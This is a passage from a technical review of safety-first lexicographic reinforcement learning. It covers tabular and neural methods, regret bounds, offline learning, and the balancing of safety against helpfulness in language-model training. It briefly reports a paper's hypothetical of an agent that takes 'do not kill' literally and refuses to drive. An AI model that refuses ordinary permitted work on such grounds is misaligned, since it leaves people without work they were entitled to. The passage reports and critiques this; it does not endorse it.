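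The second method gives -1 for a failed mission instead of 0, which moves the equivalent threshold from 0.88 to 0.76. A ship that went out directly now arrives at planet B with an expected reward so far of -0.1, which reflects the risk of the outward leg. Returning directly would bring its total to $-0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7$, below the threshold, so it returns indirectly. This works only if the penalty is given early enough to count in the expected reward at planet B. When Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the penalty, the expected reward on arrival was 0 again, and none of the 20 runs found the best policy.

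The third method, MOSS, counts the episodes that visit each state and records the average return in those episodes. It uses these figures and the overall average return to calculate the average return in episodes that miss the state, which lets it estimate the average return each action would give over all episodes. A further test changed the travel times so that going out indirectly and returning directly became the best policy. MOSS still preferred to go out directly and return indirectly, and it never found the best policy in 20 runs, at either learning rate. MOSS's figures include exploratory episodes, so the agent underestimates how often its intended policy reaches planet B. Its perfect score on the original problem is therefore weak evidence that it can handle branches in general.

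The last method chooses one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, so the agent makes no separate decision at planet B. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the paper, report that with a decayed learning rate the method found the best policy in all but one trial across every variant of the problem. This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but the method works only for tiny problems because the number of policies grows so quickly. With three actions, it rises from nine for two states to about 3.5 billion for 20. Ding and colleagues also mention K-learning, a 2024 method that bases its values on everything that has happened in the episode. It usually finds the best policy in such problems, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

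Planning with a known model avoids the difficulty, because a planner can weigh all the branches together. Vamplew and colleagues also suggest methods that search over whole policies. A designer who can accept a random choice between policies at the start of each episode can use the mixture above, which beats every deterministic policy that meets the threshold.

### Noisy values near a threshold

The column for the constant learning rate shows a separate problem, noise in the estimated values. An agent that chooses among whole policies makes no local decisions, but this noise still left it with the wrong policy in 6 of 20 runs. In one run, the policy of going directly both ways had several lucky missions in a row, which raised its estimated success rate above 0.88, although its true rate is 0.81.

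The best policy's true success rate is 0.9, which is 0.02 above the threshold. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, an estimate of this rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.021, so it falls below the threshold roughly a sixth of the time. Teleporting out and returning indirectly has a true success rate of 0.85, but its estimate rises above the threshold roughly an eighth of the time. The final policy therefore depends partly on when training stops.

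Such errors matter less with a single reward. If an error of $\varepsilon$ in one estimate makes a worse action look better, the agent loses at most $\varepsilon$ by choosing it. Ding and colleagues point out that a threshold removes this limit, because a tiny error can make an unacceptable action look acceptable.

Noise also affects the strict order, because a tolerance is a sharp cutoff, like a threshold, and the estimated risk of the robot's shortcut never settles at a constant learning rate. The symptom is a preferred policy that keeps changing late in training or differs between runs with different random seeds. Decaying the learning rate has good experimental support as a remedy. In the tests on the original problem, it raised the success rate of all three modified methods to 20 out of 20. It is also one of the conditions of the convergence theorem for the strict order. However, it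 cannot correct a method that targets the wrong policy, as the baseline's results show.

### Averages that hide different outcomes

An action value is an average over the action's possible outcomes. If the designer's preferences are not a weighted sum, the average can look better or worse than any of those outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference. A route with six wall scuffs on half its trips and none on the others averages three scuffs, so it appears to meet a limit of three per trip, although half the trips break it.

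Their experiments use rewards with three components and a score equal to twice the first component minus the product of the other two. One action is equally likely to give (7, -1, -5) or (7, -5, -1), both of which score 9. The other always gives (8, -3, -3), which scores 7. Someone who cares about the score of each episode should therefore prefer the uncertain action, but its average reward is (7, -3, -3), which scores only 5. The researchers trained an agent 100 times for each combination of settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one run ended with the wrong choice.

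The same mistake can occur in a deterministic environment. Suppose the first action leads to a state where the agent can choose between (7, -1, -5) and (7, -5, -1). Both score 9, so a standard agent picks between them at random. Its learned value for the first action then drifts towards the average of the two vectors, and the agent chooses the alternative that scores 7 instead.

Breaking ties in a fixed way removes this randomness. When the agent always chose the lower-numbered of two tied actions, 1,493 fewer runs ended with the wrong policy, a reduction equal to almost 30 per cent of all runs. Most of this gain came from removing the randomness rather than from favouring the right first action, which had the lower number, because always choosing the higher-numbered action still prevented 1,385 wrong results. Some settings still gave the wrong policy in every run. Vamplew and colleagues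 attribute this to changes in the preferred action during learning, which also mix different outcomes into one estimate. When they made one of the tied actions worse by 0.0001 in its first component, almost all runs found the best policy.

Under a strict order with exact values, two actions tie completely only if they agree on every component, so averaging them changes nothing. With a small tolerance, tied actions can differ only slightly. The problem therefore mainly affects thresholds on single episodes and other non-linear scores. A designer can detect it by scoring each test episode separately and comparing the mean of those scores with the score of the average reward. Experiments support fixed tie-breaking as a partial remedy. Vamplew and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, learning the full distribution of outcomes for each action. This would keep the scuff-free trips separate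 from the bad ones.

They did test what happens when the estimated values are too high, a common fault of Q-learning. In a treasure-hunting problem with ten policies, they added the same amount to every value and chose the policy that then looked best, repeating this 1,000 times with different preferences. A weighted sum always gave the right choice, because a uniform error leaves the ranking unchanged. With a threshold, small errors caused many wrong choices, and large ones made almost every choice wrong.

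The robot's crowded corridor has a safety value of -0.02 and fails a threshold of -0.01, but it passes if every estimate is too high by 0.011. Strict ordering and slack depend only on differences between values, so an error shared by all the estimates cancels out. This favours Li and Czarnecki's slack version when the estimates may all be too high or too low together. Errors that differ between actions do not cancel, and in the treasure-hunting test they also caused errors with the weighted sum, though less often than with the threshold.

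## Using neural networks and continuous actions

A table of action values needs an entry for every action in every state. This works for a robot with five possible moves, but other robots may measure their position to the millimetre and turn their wheels at any speed within a range. Designers of such robots replace the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes the state as input and returns estimated values, and training adjusts the parameters to bring those estimates closer to what the robot experiences.

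Strict priority is harder to maintain with a neural network and continuous actions, because the network's estimates are never exact and the agent cannot check each action to see whether it is permitted.

### Errors larger than the tolerance

Table entries are separate, so a collision in the crowded corridor changes only that corridor's entry. A network uses the same parameters for every state, so the same collision also shifts its estimates for the ramp and the lift. Some error may therefore remain no matter how long training continues.

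The tabular theorem relies on these errors shrinking to zero. With a gap of 0.001 between the ramp and the shortcut, a tolerance can reliably keep the right actions only if every error is below 0.00025. Suppose a network's errors reach 0.005, half a per cent of the value of a collision. That is a good fit by ordinary standards, but the network may estimate the ramp and the lift at -0.004 and the shortcut at 0.001. A tolerance of 0.0005 then permits only the shortcut. Raising the tolerance to 0.01 brings back the ramp but usually keeps the shortcut too, and the robot takes the shortcut because it has the higher task value.

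Continuous actions also make exact ties rare. Suppose the robot's safety value falls by $0.1\theta^2$ when it steers $\theta$ radians away from the centre line of a corridor. Without slack, the robot may only steer straight ahead. With a per-step slack of 0.001, it may choose any angle up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to either side, but it still has to search that range. Dividing each control into ten settings works for one steering angle, but gives a billion combinations for a robot arm with nine controls.

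### A deep Q-network for each reward

If there are only a few actions, lexicographic Q-learning can use deep Q-networks instead of tables. Each network takes a state and returns one value for each action. Skalse and colleagues call this version LDQN. It stores up to 100,000 past moves and trains on random samples from them, with the same update rule and safety filter as the table version.

The researchers set the tolerance as a share of the best value in each state, 5 per cent in two of their test tasks and 0.1 per cent in the third. If the best safety value is close to zero, the tolerance is too, and network errors determine which actions fall within it. When they tried six tolerances between 0 and 1 in one task, performance changed only gradually. This is reassuring for that task, but less so for tasks where safe and unsafe actions have nearly equal values.

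### Policy gradients with a growing weight on safety

Policy-gradient methods don't need a list of actions, because the network outputs an action or a probability distribution over actions. The agent uses its experience to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the expected return fastest, and then moves the parameters in that direction. Many versions also train a second network, the critic, to estimate values, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

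Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected safety and task returns of a policy with parameters $\theta$. Skalse and colleagues maximise $J_1$, record the level $k_1$ it reaches, and then maximise $J_2$ while keeping $J_1$ above $k_1 - \xi$, where $\xi$ is a tolerance that shrinks during training. They enforce this lower bound with a non-negative multiplier $\lambda$, which rises while $J_1$ is below the bound and falls towards zero while $J_1$ is above it.

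Running these stages one after another can be slow, so the agent learns both objectives at once, with a learning rate $\beta_1$ for safety and a much smaller rate $\beta_2$ for the task. Each update changes the parameters by

$$(\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla J_1 + \beta_2\,\nabla J_2$$

where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient. This is the same direction as for a weighted sum with a weight of $\beta_1/\beta_2 + \lambda$ on safety. The convergence theorem requires $\beta_2/\beta_1$ to shrink to zero, so the weight eventually passes any fixed level, including the 1,988 at which the delivery robot gives up the shortcut.

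The designer no longer has to know that number, but the robot may take a long time to reach it. Learning rates of $t^{-0.55}$ and $t^{-0.95}$ at step $t$ satisfy the theorem's conditions and give a ratio of $t^{0.4}$, which passes 1,988 after about 180 million updates. The multiplier adds little, because the shortcut's safety shortfall is only 0.0009. Starting $\beta_2$ a thousand times lower would reduce the 180 million updates to a few, but the robot would learn its task far more slowly.

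The theorem extends the guarantee of a single-reward algorithm to the lexicographic algorithm built from it. Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to two algorithms. Lexicographic A2C (LA2C) reaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, if its critics are linear functions of chosen features. Lexicographic PPO (LPPO), which penalises large changes to the policy, can reach a global optimum, but the remaining error disappears only as its two-layer networks become infinitely wide. With a network of practical size, the error could exceed 0.0009.

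### Tests against constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues compared LDQN, LA2C and LPPO with three constrained methods, running each algorithm ten times in each of three simulated tasks.

| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Cost limit for the constrained methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Keeping a pole on a cart as high as possible | Moving the cart outside a safe region | 10 |
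| GridNav | Reaching a goal quickly | Entering an unsafe square | 5 |
| Intersection | 10 for driving to a destination through dense traffic | 1 for each collision | 1 |

RCPO and AproPO had to keep the average cost within the limit, and VaR_AC had to keep the cost within the limit with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The lexicographic methods were designed to minimise cost before considering reward. A constrained method can therefore have a higher cost than a lexicographic one and still succeed if it meets its constraint.

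In CartSafe, all methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. LDQN earned the most reward among the safer methods, roughly as much as two standard algorithms. LA2C and LPPO reduced cost further but earned less reward.

In GridNav, LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned the most. LDQN's result could be correct behaviour when safety has strict priority. The environment moves the agent in a random direction with probability 0.1 at each step, so going near an unsafe square carries some risk, and the safest policy may be to stay away from the goal. Alternatively, a tolerance near zero may have let network errors rule out routes that were equally safe. Lexicographic value iteration could determine which explanation is right, because the grid has finitely many states.

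In the Intersection task, no method reduced collisions below that of a random agent, but task reward rose. LA2C and RCPO earned the most task reward among the lexicographic and constrained methods. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agents improved on the second objective when the first was too difficult.

Under the strict order, if no policy could reduce collisions, all policies would tie on safety and the task reward should decide. But an algorithm's failure to find a safer policy is weak evidence that none exists. When a safety network cannot distinguish careful actions from reckless ones, its estimates for both may fall within the tolerance. Every action then passes the filter, and the agent behaves as if it had only a task reward.

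This failure can also be mistaken for success, since the reward curve rises as it would for a well-trained agent. When a machine that can hurt people fails gracefully, it usually stops or hands control to a person. A designer could come closer to this by keeping the task reward off until the collision rate falls below a set level.

### Reusing separately learned values

For continuous actions, *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht et al., 2023) still filters actions by their values, but samples them instead of listing them. Its method, PSQD, first learns each objective separately by soft Q-learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The bonus keeps the agent from settling on a single safest action, so it learns about many nearly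 equal ones and can later choose among them according to the task.

Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the safety value of action $a$ is within the slack of the best one in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. PSQD combines the two value functions as

$$Q(s,a) = \ln c(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)$$

Since $\ln 1 = 0$, a permitted action keeps its task value. The logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity, so every other action has a probability of zero. Rietz and colleagues point out that this turns the ranked problem into one with a single reward. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that no single reward can rank policies lexicographically, because $c$ depends on safety values that the agent has to learn first.

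To find permitted actions, the agent draws candidates from its learned safety policy, which mostly produces safe ones. It rejects those with $c = 0$ and chooses among the rest, favouring those with a high task value. Drawing candidates uniformly would fail when there are many controls. With nine controls, if a tenth of each one's range were safe, only one in a billion random settings would be safe on all nine.

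Simply combining the two networks has the same fault as learning independent tables, because the task values assume that the agent can later take actions the filter forbids. In one test, an agent had to reach the top of a map without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. The combined agent never collided, but it sometimes drove up into the opening and got stuck. Training the task network further on permitted actions taught the agent to go around the obstacle. This training could use only stored data from the earlier training, with the forbidden moves removed, and the agent then performed about as well as a conventional path planner.

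PSQD had no collisions while learning the task, whereas all five alternatives did. One alternative subtracted 100 from the task reward for each forbidden action instead of removing the action. Some alternatives earned more task reward than PSQD because they took the quicker route through the obstacle. In another test, PSQD controlled a simulated robot arm with nine controls and reached around a forbidden volume, while an agent that added the two value functions moved the arm through it.

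PSQD, which Rietz and colleagues present as a framework for safe exploration, protects the agent only after the safety network has learned what to avoid. In the first stage, the agent learned this partly from penalties for hitting the obstacle. The outcome also depended strongly on the slack.

| Slack | Safety | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Optimal | No improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Near-optimal | Considerable improvement |
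| 3.98, 10 or 100 | Agent hit the obstacle | Optimal |

The designer has to choose the slack by hand, on the same scale as the learned values. Rietz and colleagues suggest inspecting those values in important states and choosing a slack that excludes the unwanted actions. This works only if the designer knows which states to inspect.

The bonus for randomness makes the choice harder, because soft values are also higher where the robot has more options. At the delivery robot's junction, the three actions have safety values of 0, 0 and -0.001, but the junction's soft value is $\ln(e^0 + e^0 + e^{-0.001})$, or about 1.10. The side corridor therefore scores about 0.99 from the depot. A back staircase straight to the goal has no collision risk but also no further choices, so it scores 0, and with a slack of 0.0015 the robot would reject it.

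Multiplying the safety reward by 100,000 makes the bonus small by comparison. The side corridor then scores about 0.62 and the staircase still scores 0. The shortcut's risk lowers its value by 100, so a slack of 1 allows both safe routes and rules out the shortcut.

### Projecting one gradient against another

A policy-gradient method can also protect safety by changing the direction of each step. Suppose a two-parameter policy has safety gradient $(1, 0)$ and task gradient $(-1, 1)$. Following the task gradient would lower safety. Removing the component that opposes the safety gradient leaves $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. This projects the task gradient onto the half-space of directions that do not oppose the safety gradient.

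This protects safety only for infinitely small steps. If the safety return is $-\frac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2)$ and the parameters are at $(-1, 0)$, the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$, but a perpendicular step of $s(0, 1)$ still lowers safety by $s^2/2$. Tercan and Prabhu therefore project the task gradient onto a narrower cone of directions within $90 - \Delta$ degrees of the safety gradient. With $\Delta = 10$, the projected task gradient is about $(0.14, 0.80)$. Any step along this vector shorter than about 0.43 times its length raises safety.

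Their algorithm improves the first objective until it reaches its threshold, then follows the gradient of the next. It projects that gradient onto cones around the gradients of the higher-priority objectives, which is meant to keep those objectives from declining. An optional rule ignores a higher-priority objective while it exceeds its threshold, so the agent can give up some of the surplus. The proof that higher-priority objectives never decline assumes every return is a smooth, concave function of the policy's parameters, which is generally untrue for neural networks.

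Tercan and Prabhu tested the method on the kinds of maze where thresholded Q-learning fails. They counted a run as solving the maze if its policy succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes. Of 10 runs, 7 solved the maze when avoiding penalty tiles ranked above speed, and 4 did when reaching the goal ranked above avoiding the tiles. A designer would therefore have to train several agents and test each one, even for a small maze. In the fruit-tree benchmark, which they ran three times, projection onto cones could find the right fruit, while projection onto half-spaces failed.

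This method also struggles with rare harms because it estimates each gradient from the rewards in one episode. A trip without a collision has a safety return of 0, so its estimated safety gradient is also 0 and cannot correct the task gradient. On the delivery robot's shortcut, 999 of every 1,000 trips have no collision, and about 90 per cent of 100-trip batches contain none. A critic helps because it retains information about earlier collisions.

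*LPPG-RL*, by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, handles all the objectives in a single projection. It takes the lowest-ranked objective's gradient and looks for the closest direction that opposes none of the higher-ranked gradients. Correcting for one objective can undo the correction for another, so the method uses Dykstra's algorithm, which cycles through each objective's half-space of allowed directions and keeps track of what each projection removed. With one goal and two safety constraints, Dykstra's algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds per search, compared with 18 to 27 milliseconds for three general-purpose solvers. The advantage had almost disappeared with 50 goals, and with 100 one of the solvers was slightly faster.

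For each update, LPPG-RL also picks a rank at random and ignores the objectives below it. With three objectives, about a third of the updates use only the top one. Qiu and colleagues call this subproblem exploration and use it to keep an objective from getting stuck when every direction that would improve it conflicts with another objective.

The LPPG-RL experiments used PPO as the underlying algorithm. The agent's objectives, in order of priority, were to stay within the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps each, and higher is better in every column.

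| Method | Stay within the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection | 100 | -19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | -20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | -12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full LPPG-RL method avoided the obstacle, but a strict comparison of these averages ranks it last, because 98 is less than 100 on the top objective. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to exploration noise. If the comparison allows a tolerance of 2, LPPG-RL ranks first.

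With two goals, cone projection scored 98, 0, 631 and 246, and LPPG-RL scored 96, 0, 587 and 459. Cone projection is therefore better under strict priority order here too. Qiu and colleagues prefer LPPG-RL by a threshold criterion, because it completed all four subtasks. Subproblem exploration helped restore the intended goal order. Without it, the agent scored 199 on the higher-ranked goal and 604 on the lower-ranked one.

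The convergence theorem has a gap that cones would close. It limits the step size to

$$\frac{2\,g_i \cdot d}{L_i\,\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

for every objective $i$, where $g_i$ is its gradient, $d$ is the chosen direction and $L_i$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. When the task conflicts with safety, projection onto a half-space gives a direction perpendicular to the safety gradient, as in the example above. Then $g_1 \cdot d = 0$ and the largest allowed step is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees no progress in exactly the situation that requires a projection. Qiu and colleagues also assume that the priority order never changes.

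### Safety and helpfulness in language models

In reinforcement learning for a chat model, the prompt serves as the state and the reply as the action. Separate neural networks, called reward models, can score each reply for safety and helpfulness. Developers often keep these scores separate without giving safety strict priority.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and combines the scores into one reward. If a full answer would score badly on safety, the model can still earn reward by offering a safe alternative. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which is for models that also handle images, balances the two scores differently depending on the query. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) looks for compromises on the Pareto front.

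*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares several designs for a chat model, including a weighted sum, a penalty for falling below a safety threshold, and training for safety first and helpfulness second. It suggests giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness. A reply that gains 0.5 in helpfulness and loses 0.2 in safety then still gets a higher total score. The guide calls the staged version lexicographic, but training in stages does not by itself enforce a priority, because the second stage can undo the first unless something limits the loss of safety.

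Other papers do propose a ranked order. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that moral principles in a developer's system-level instructions should take lexicographic priority over a user's requests. It also warns that an agent taking "do not kill" literally might refuse to drive, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a training method that puts one objective ahead of the others and applies it to several settings, including one that ranks safety above helpfulness.

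*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) builds the priority order into the training data. The model writes several replies to each prompt, scores them itself for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved reply. A filter keeps the replies only if the improved one beats all the others on both scores and the scores vary neither too much nor too little. The method then pairs up the replies and prefers the more harmless one in each pair, or the more helpful one if they tie on harmlessness. Training makes the preferred reply more likely. The method has no separate value functions, so the priority exists only in these pairs.

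They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on replies to 300 prompts. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged the trained model's answers to 500 test prompts from the same dataset.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Self-Criticism, in which the model critiques its own replies | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| Weighted training, 9 parts harmlessness to 1 part helpfulness | 9.90 | 6.17 |
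| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |
| SPA with a standard training loss | 9.96 | 5.80 |

SPA matched the weighted method on harmlessness and was more helpful. If harmlessness strictly comes first, however, the best model is the variant with the standard loss, which scored 0.06 higher on harmlessness and 1.34 lower on helpfulness. Huang and colleagues favour the full method because it gives the best trade-off, but a strict priority does not allow harmlessness to be traded for helpfulness. On a second dataset not used in training, SPA raised harmlessness from 8.22 to 9.29, while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

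The training loss also weakens the priority of harmlessness, because it gives more weight to pairs whose total scores (harmlessness plus helpfulness) differ more. Suppose one reply scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 6. The intended order ranks the first higher, but both totals are 14, so the pair has zero weight and the model learns nothing from it. A pair in which one reply is better on both scores gets a large weight, although any sensible specification would rank it the same way. Weighting each pair by its difference in harmlessness, and using helpfulness only for ties, would preserve more of the intended order.

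## How much data is needed and how to test the result

The convergence theorem for lexicographic Q-learning describes only how the agent behaves after unlimited exploration. Anyone building or approving a robot also needs to know how badly it may perform after a given number of trips, and how many test trips would show that it is safe enough.

### A regret bound for lexicographic learning

Xue and colleagues gave the first finite-data guarantee of this kind for multi-objective reinforcement learning. It limits regret, the total value an agent loses while learning compared with a lexicographically optimal policy $\pi^*$. For objective $i$ over $K$ episodes,

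$$R_i(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_i^{\pi^*}(x_k) - V_i^{\pi_k}(x_k)\right]$$

where $x_k$ is the starting state of episode $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent follows in it. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, there is no discounting, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

The result applies to linear MDPs, where $d$ numbers called features describe each action in each state, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. Any finite MDP is a linear MDP if each action in each state has its own feature. The delivery robot needs six features, one for each action in its table and one for having finished.

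With probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number chosen in advance,

$$R_i(K) \le \tilde{O}\left(\Lambda_i\sqrt{d^2H^4K}\right), \qquad \Lambda_i = 1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{i-1}$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Regret grows with the square root of $K$, so halving the average regret per episode takes about four times as many episodes. $\lambda$ measures how sharply the objectives conflict. If $\lambda = 10$, the factor $\Lambda_i$ is 1 for the first objective, 11 for the second and 111 for the third. The third objective then needs $111^2$, or about 12,000, times as many episodes as the first to guarantee the same average regret.

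The algorithm has four main steps:

1. After each episode, it estimates the action values for every objective by least squares, starting from the last step of the episode and working backwards.
2. When choosing an action, it starts with all of them and an uncertainty limit of 1/2. If any remaining action is more uncertain than the limit, the agent takes that action to learn about it.
3. Otherwise, it goes through the objectives in order and removes actions whose estimated values are too far below the best remaining one. It then halves the limit and returns to step 2.
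4. Once the uncertainty of every remaining action is at most $1/\sqrt{K}$, it eliminates actions one last time and picks at random from the rest.

With a separate feature for each action, the uncertainty about an action after $n$ tries of it is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. Reducing this to 1/2 takes three tries of each action, and reducing it to 1/4 takes fifteen.

The factor $\Lambda_i$ comes from the margins in step 3. Xue and colleagues give an example with three actions whose values are (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1). The first action is lexicographically optimal. Early on, the agent cannot reliably tell 4 from 5, so the third action passes the first objective. Its value of 10 on the second objective would eliminate the optimal action, which has only 5. To prevent this, the algorithm widens the margin for the second objective by $\lambda$ times the loss it may have tolerated on the first. The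 wider margin lets more poor actions through to the third objective, which therefore needs an even wider margin. This gives $\Lambda_i = 1 + \lambda\Lambda_{i-1}$.

### What λ measures

The parameter $\lambda$ is an upper limit on how much an action can gain on one objective for each unit it loses on a higher-priority one. At the robot's junction, the shortcut gains 1.988 units of task value over the ramp and loses 0.001 of safety value, so $\lambda$ must be at least 1,988. A weighted sum also switches from the shortcut to the ramp at this weight. Rescaling the task reward to lie between 0 and 1 lowers this minimum to about 153, but the designer still has to know the number and supply it to the algorithm, and avoiding that was one attraction of a strict priority.

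Xue and colleagues leave open whether a comparable bound is possible without it. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) has a similar penalty for lower-ranked objectives, but the penalty disappears when the paper's trade-off parameter is zero.

Knowing $\lambda$ can also save data. For lexicographic bandits, Xue and colleagues use it to eliminate actions using evidence from all the objectives together. Suppose an action is 0.001 worse than the best one on safety and 0.5 worse on the task, and $\lambda$ is 10. Detecting the safety gap takes on the order of a million tries. The task gap divided by $\Lambda_2 = 11$ is about 0.045, and detecting a gap of that size takes about 2,000 times fewer tries.

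The assumption behind $\lambda$ is stronger than it looks, because the proof applies it to the agent's current estimates, which depend on what the agent currently does next. It therefore excludes cases where the safest first action looks worse than another only because the agent currently follows it with a risky one. For example, suppose the shortcut's collision risk were 0.05 and the robot still took it every time it reached the junction. The side corridor would then look more dangerous than the crowded corridor, even though the safest plan starts with the side corridor.

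Another step of the proof uses an inequality that assumes fresh noise, but applies it to value functions the agent fitted to the same data. An earlier analysis for a single reward includes an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ to account for this dependence, so the bound here may grow too slowly with $d$.

### Regret and harm during learning

The robot's best policy never collides, so its safety regret is the expected number of collisions during learning. The bound allows that number to keep growing with $\sqrt{K}$ and doesn't limit the risk of any particular trip.

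The constants matter too. With $\delta = 0.05$, the explicit version of the bound falls below one collision per trip only after more than 400 billion trips. The algorithm itself is also slow. It rules out the crowded corridor when the safety margin, about $2 \times 72 \times 2^{-s}$ after $s$ rounds of elimination, drops below the corridor's risk of 0.02. That first happens at $s = 13$, which requires $4^{13}$, or about 67 million, tries of each corridor, and the robot would collide about 1.3 million times in the crowded one. A practitioner would use much smaller margins, but the theorem would no longer apply.

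If the linear model is only approximately right, with an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound gains a term proportional to $\Lambda_i\,\varepsilon dH^2K$. This term grows linearly with the number of episodes $K$, so the bound on the average no longer shrinks to zero. For the robot, an error of 0.001 gives $\varepsilon dH^2 = 0.024$, which exceeds the risk of the crowded corridor.

### Learning from logged data

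An agent can avoid causing accidents during training by learning from logs of earlier trips. LexiSafe, a method by Yang and colleagues, does this with neural networks. The main danger is that a network may assign high values to actions that don't appear in the logs. LexiSafe therefore uses implicit Q-learning, which trains the critics (the networks that estimate these values) only on logged actions.

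There are separate critics for cost and reward. Each pair estimates an action value and a state value, and the difference between them is the action's advantage. A positive cost advantage $A_c$ means that the action leads to more harm than is usual in that state. The policy learns by imitating logged actions, giving some more weight than others:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cost phase:} \quad & \exp(-\beta_c A_c) \\
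\text{reward phase:} \quad & \exp(\beta_r A_r - \mu A_c)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $A_r$ is the reward advantage, and $\beta_c$ and $\beta_r$ control how selective the imitation is. With $\beta_c = 1$, an action whose cost advantage is -1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one whose cost advantage is 1.

$\mu$ is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the estimated cost is above a limit $\kappa$ and otherwise falls towards zero. Because of this limit, LexiSafe is not purely lexicographic. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the delivery robot could take the shortcut even though the ramp is safer. In the published algorithm for a single cost, the two phases also alternate at every training step, so the cost phase doesn't finish before the reward phase begins.

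Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the cost used to update the multiplier $\mu$ from a random sample of the log. But the log records the harm done by the old controller. If that controller exceeded the limit, $\mu$ keeps rising no matter how safe the new policy becomes. If it stayed within the limit, $\mu$ can remain at zero while the new policy grows more dangerous. The version for several costs uses the cost critics instead, which is better.

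For the policy produced by the cost phase, the expected cost is at most

$$\kappa + O\left(\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,(pL\ln p + \ln(1/\varrho))}{N}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\varrho$. Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, $p$ and $L$ are the numbers of parameters and layers in the network, and $N$ is the number of logged steps. The coverage constant $C$ limits how much more often the learned policy may take an action in a given state than the log does. If only one logged trip in 100 used the side corridor, a policy that always uses it has a $C$ of at least 100 and needs 100 times as much data. If nobody ever used the ramp, no amount of data is enough. This is awkward for a safety-first agent whenever the old controller rarely took the safest route.

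A second theorem gives a bound of the same form on lost reward. Together they imply that, to bring both errors down to $\varepsilon$, the number of logged steps must be of the order of

$$\frac{pL}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\,\max\{c_{\max}^2 C_{\text{safe}},\; r_{\max}^2 C_{\text{perf}}\}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward of one step, the two $C$s are the coverage constants for the two phases, and logarithms are left out. At the discount factor of 0.995 in the experiments, $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ is 1.6 billion, so an error of 0.1 would take 160 billion steps even before allowing for the size of the network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose for deep networks. A more serious gap is that the reward phase changes the policy after the cost phase, and no theorem limits the harm done by the final policy.

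The main experiments used 12 simulated robot tasks. A normalised cost below 1 means that a policy stayed within its limit. Only three of the six methods stayed within the limit on every task. Their averages were as follows.

| Method | Velocity tasks: reward | Velocity tasks: cost | Running and circling tasks: reward | Running and circling tasks: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
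| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward and is the best of the three methods if safety only requires keeping cost under the limit. It would rank last if lower cost always took priority over reward, because its average cost was the highest in both groups of tasks. FISOR had a lower cost than LexiSafe on all 12 tasks.

Yang and colleagues also ranked two costs, crashes and speeding, in a driving simulator and tried both orders. Training brought the higher-ranked cost under its limit first, then the other, and then raised the reward. A weighted sum did not produce a satisfactory policy at any crash weight they tried, up to 5,000. The finite-weight proof suggests that learning error or poor data caused this failure, since a large enough weight would have worked with exact values.

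### A test procedure

LexiSafe's ranking depends on whether cost below the limit counts, so a tester should report each objective separately instead of combining them into one score. The table shows the results that a correct test of the delivery robot would give for four agents. The safety-only agent ignores the task reward and chooses at random between equally safe actions.

| Agent | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Task value | Decisions settled by the task reward |
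|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0 | 6.2 | 0 of 2 |
| Lexicographic, tolerance 0.0005 | 0 | 8 | 1 of 2 |
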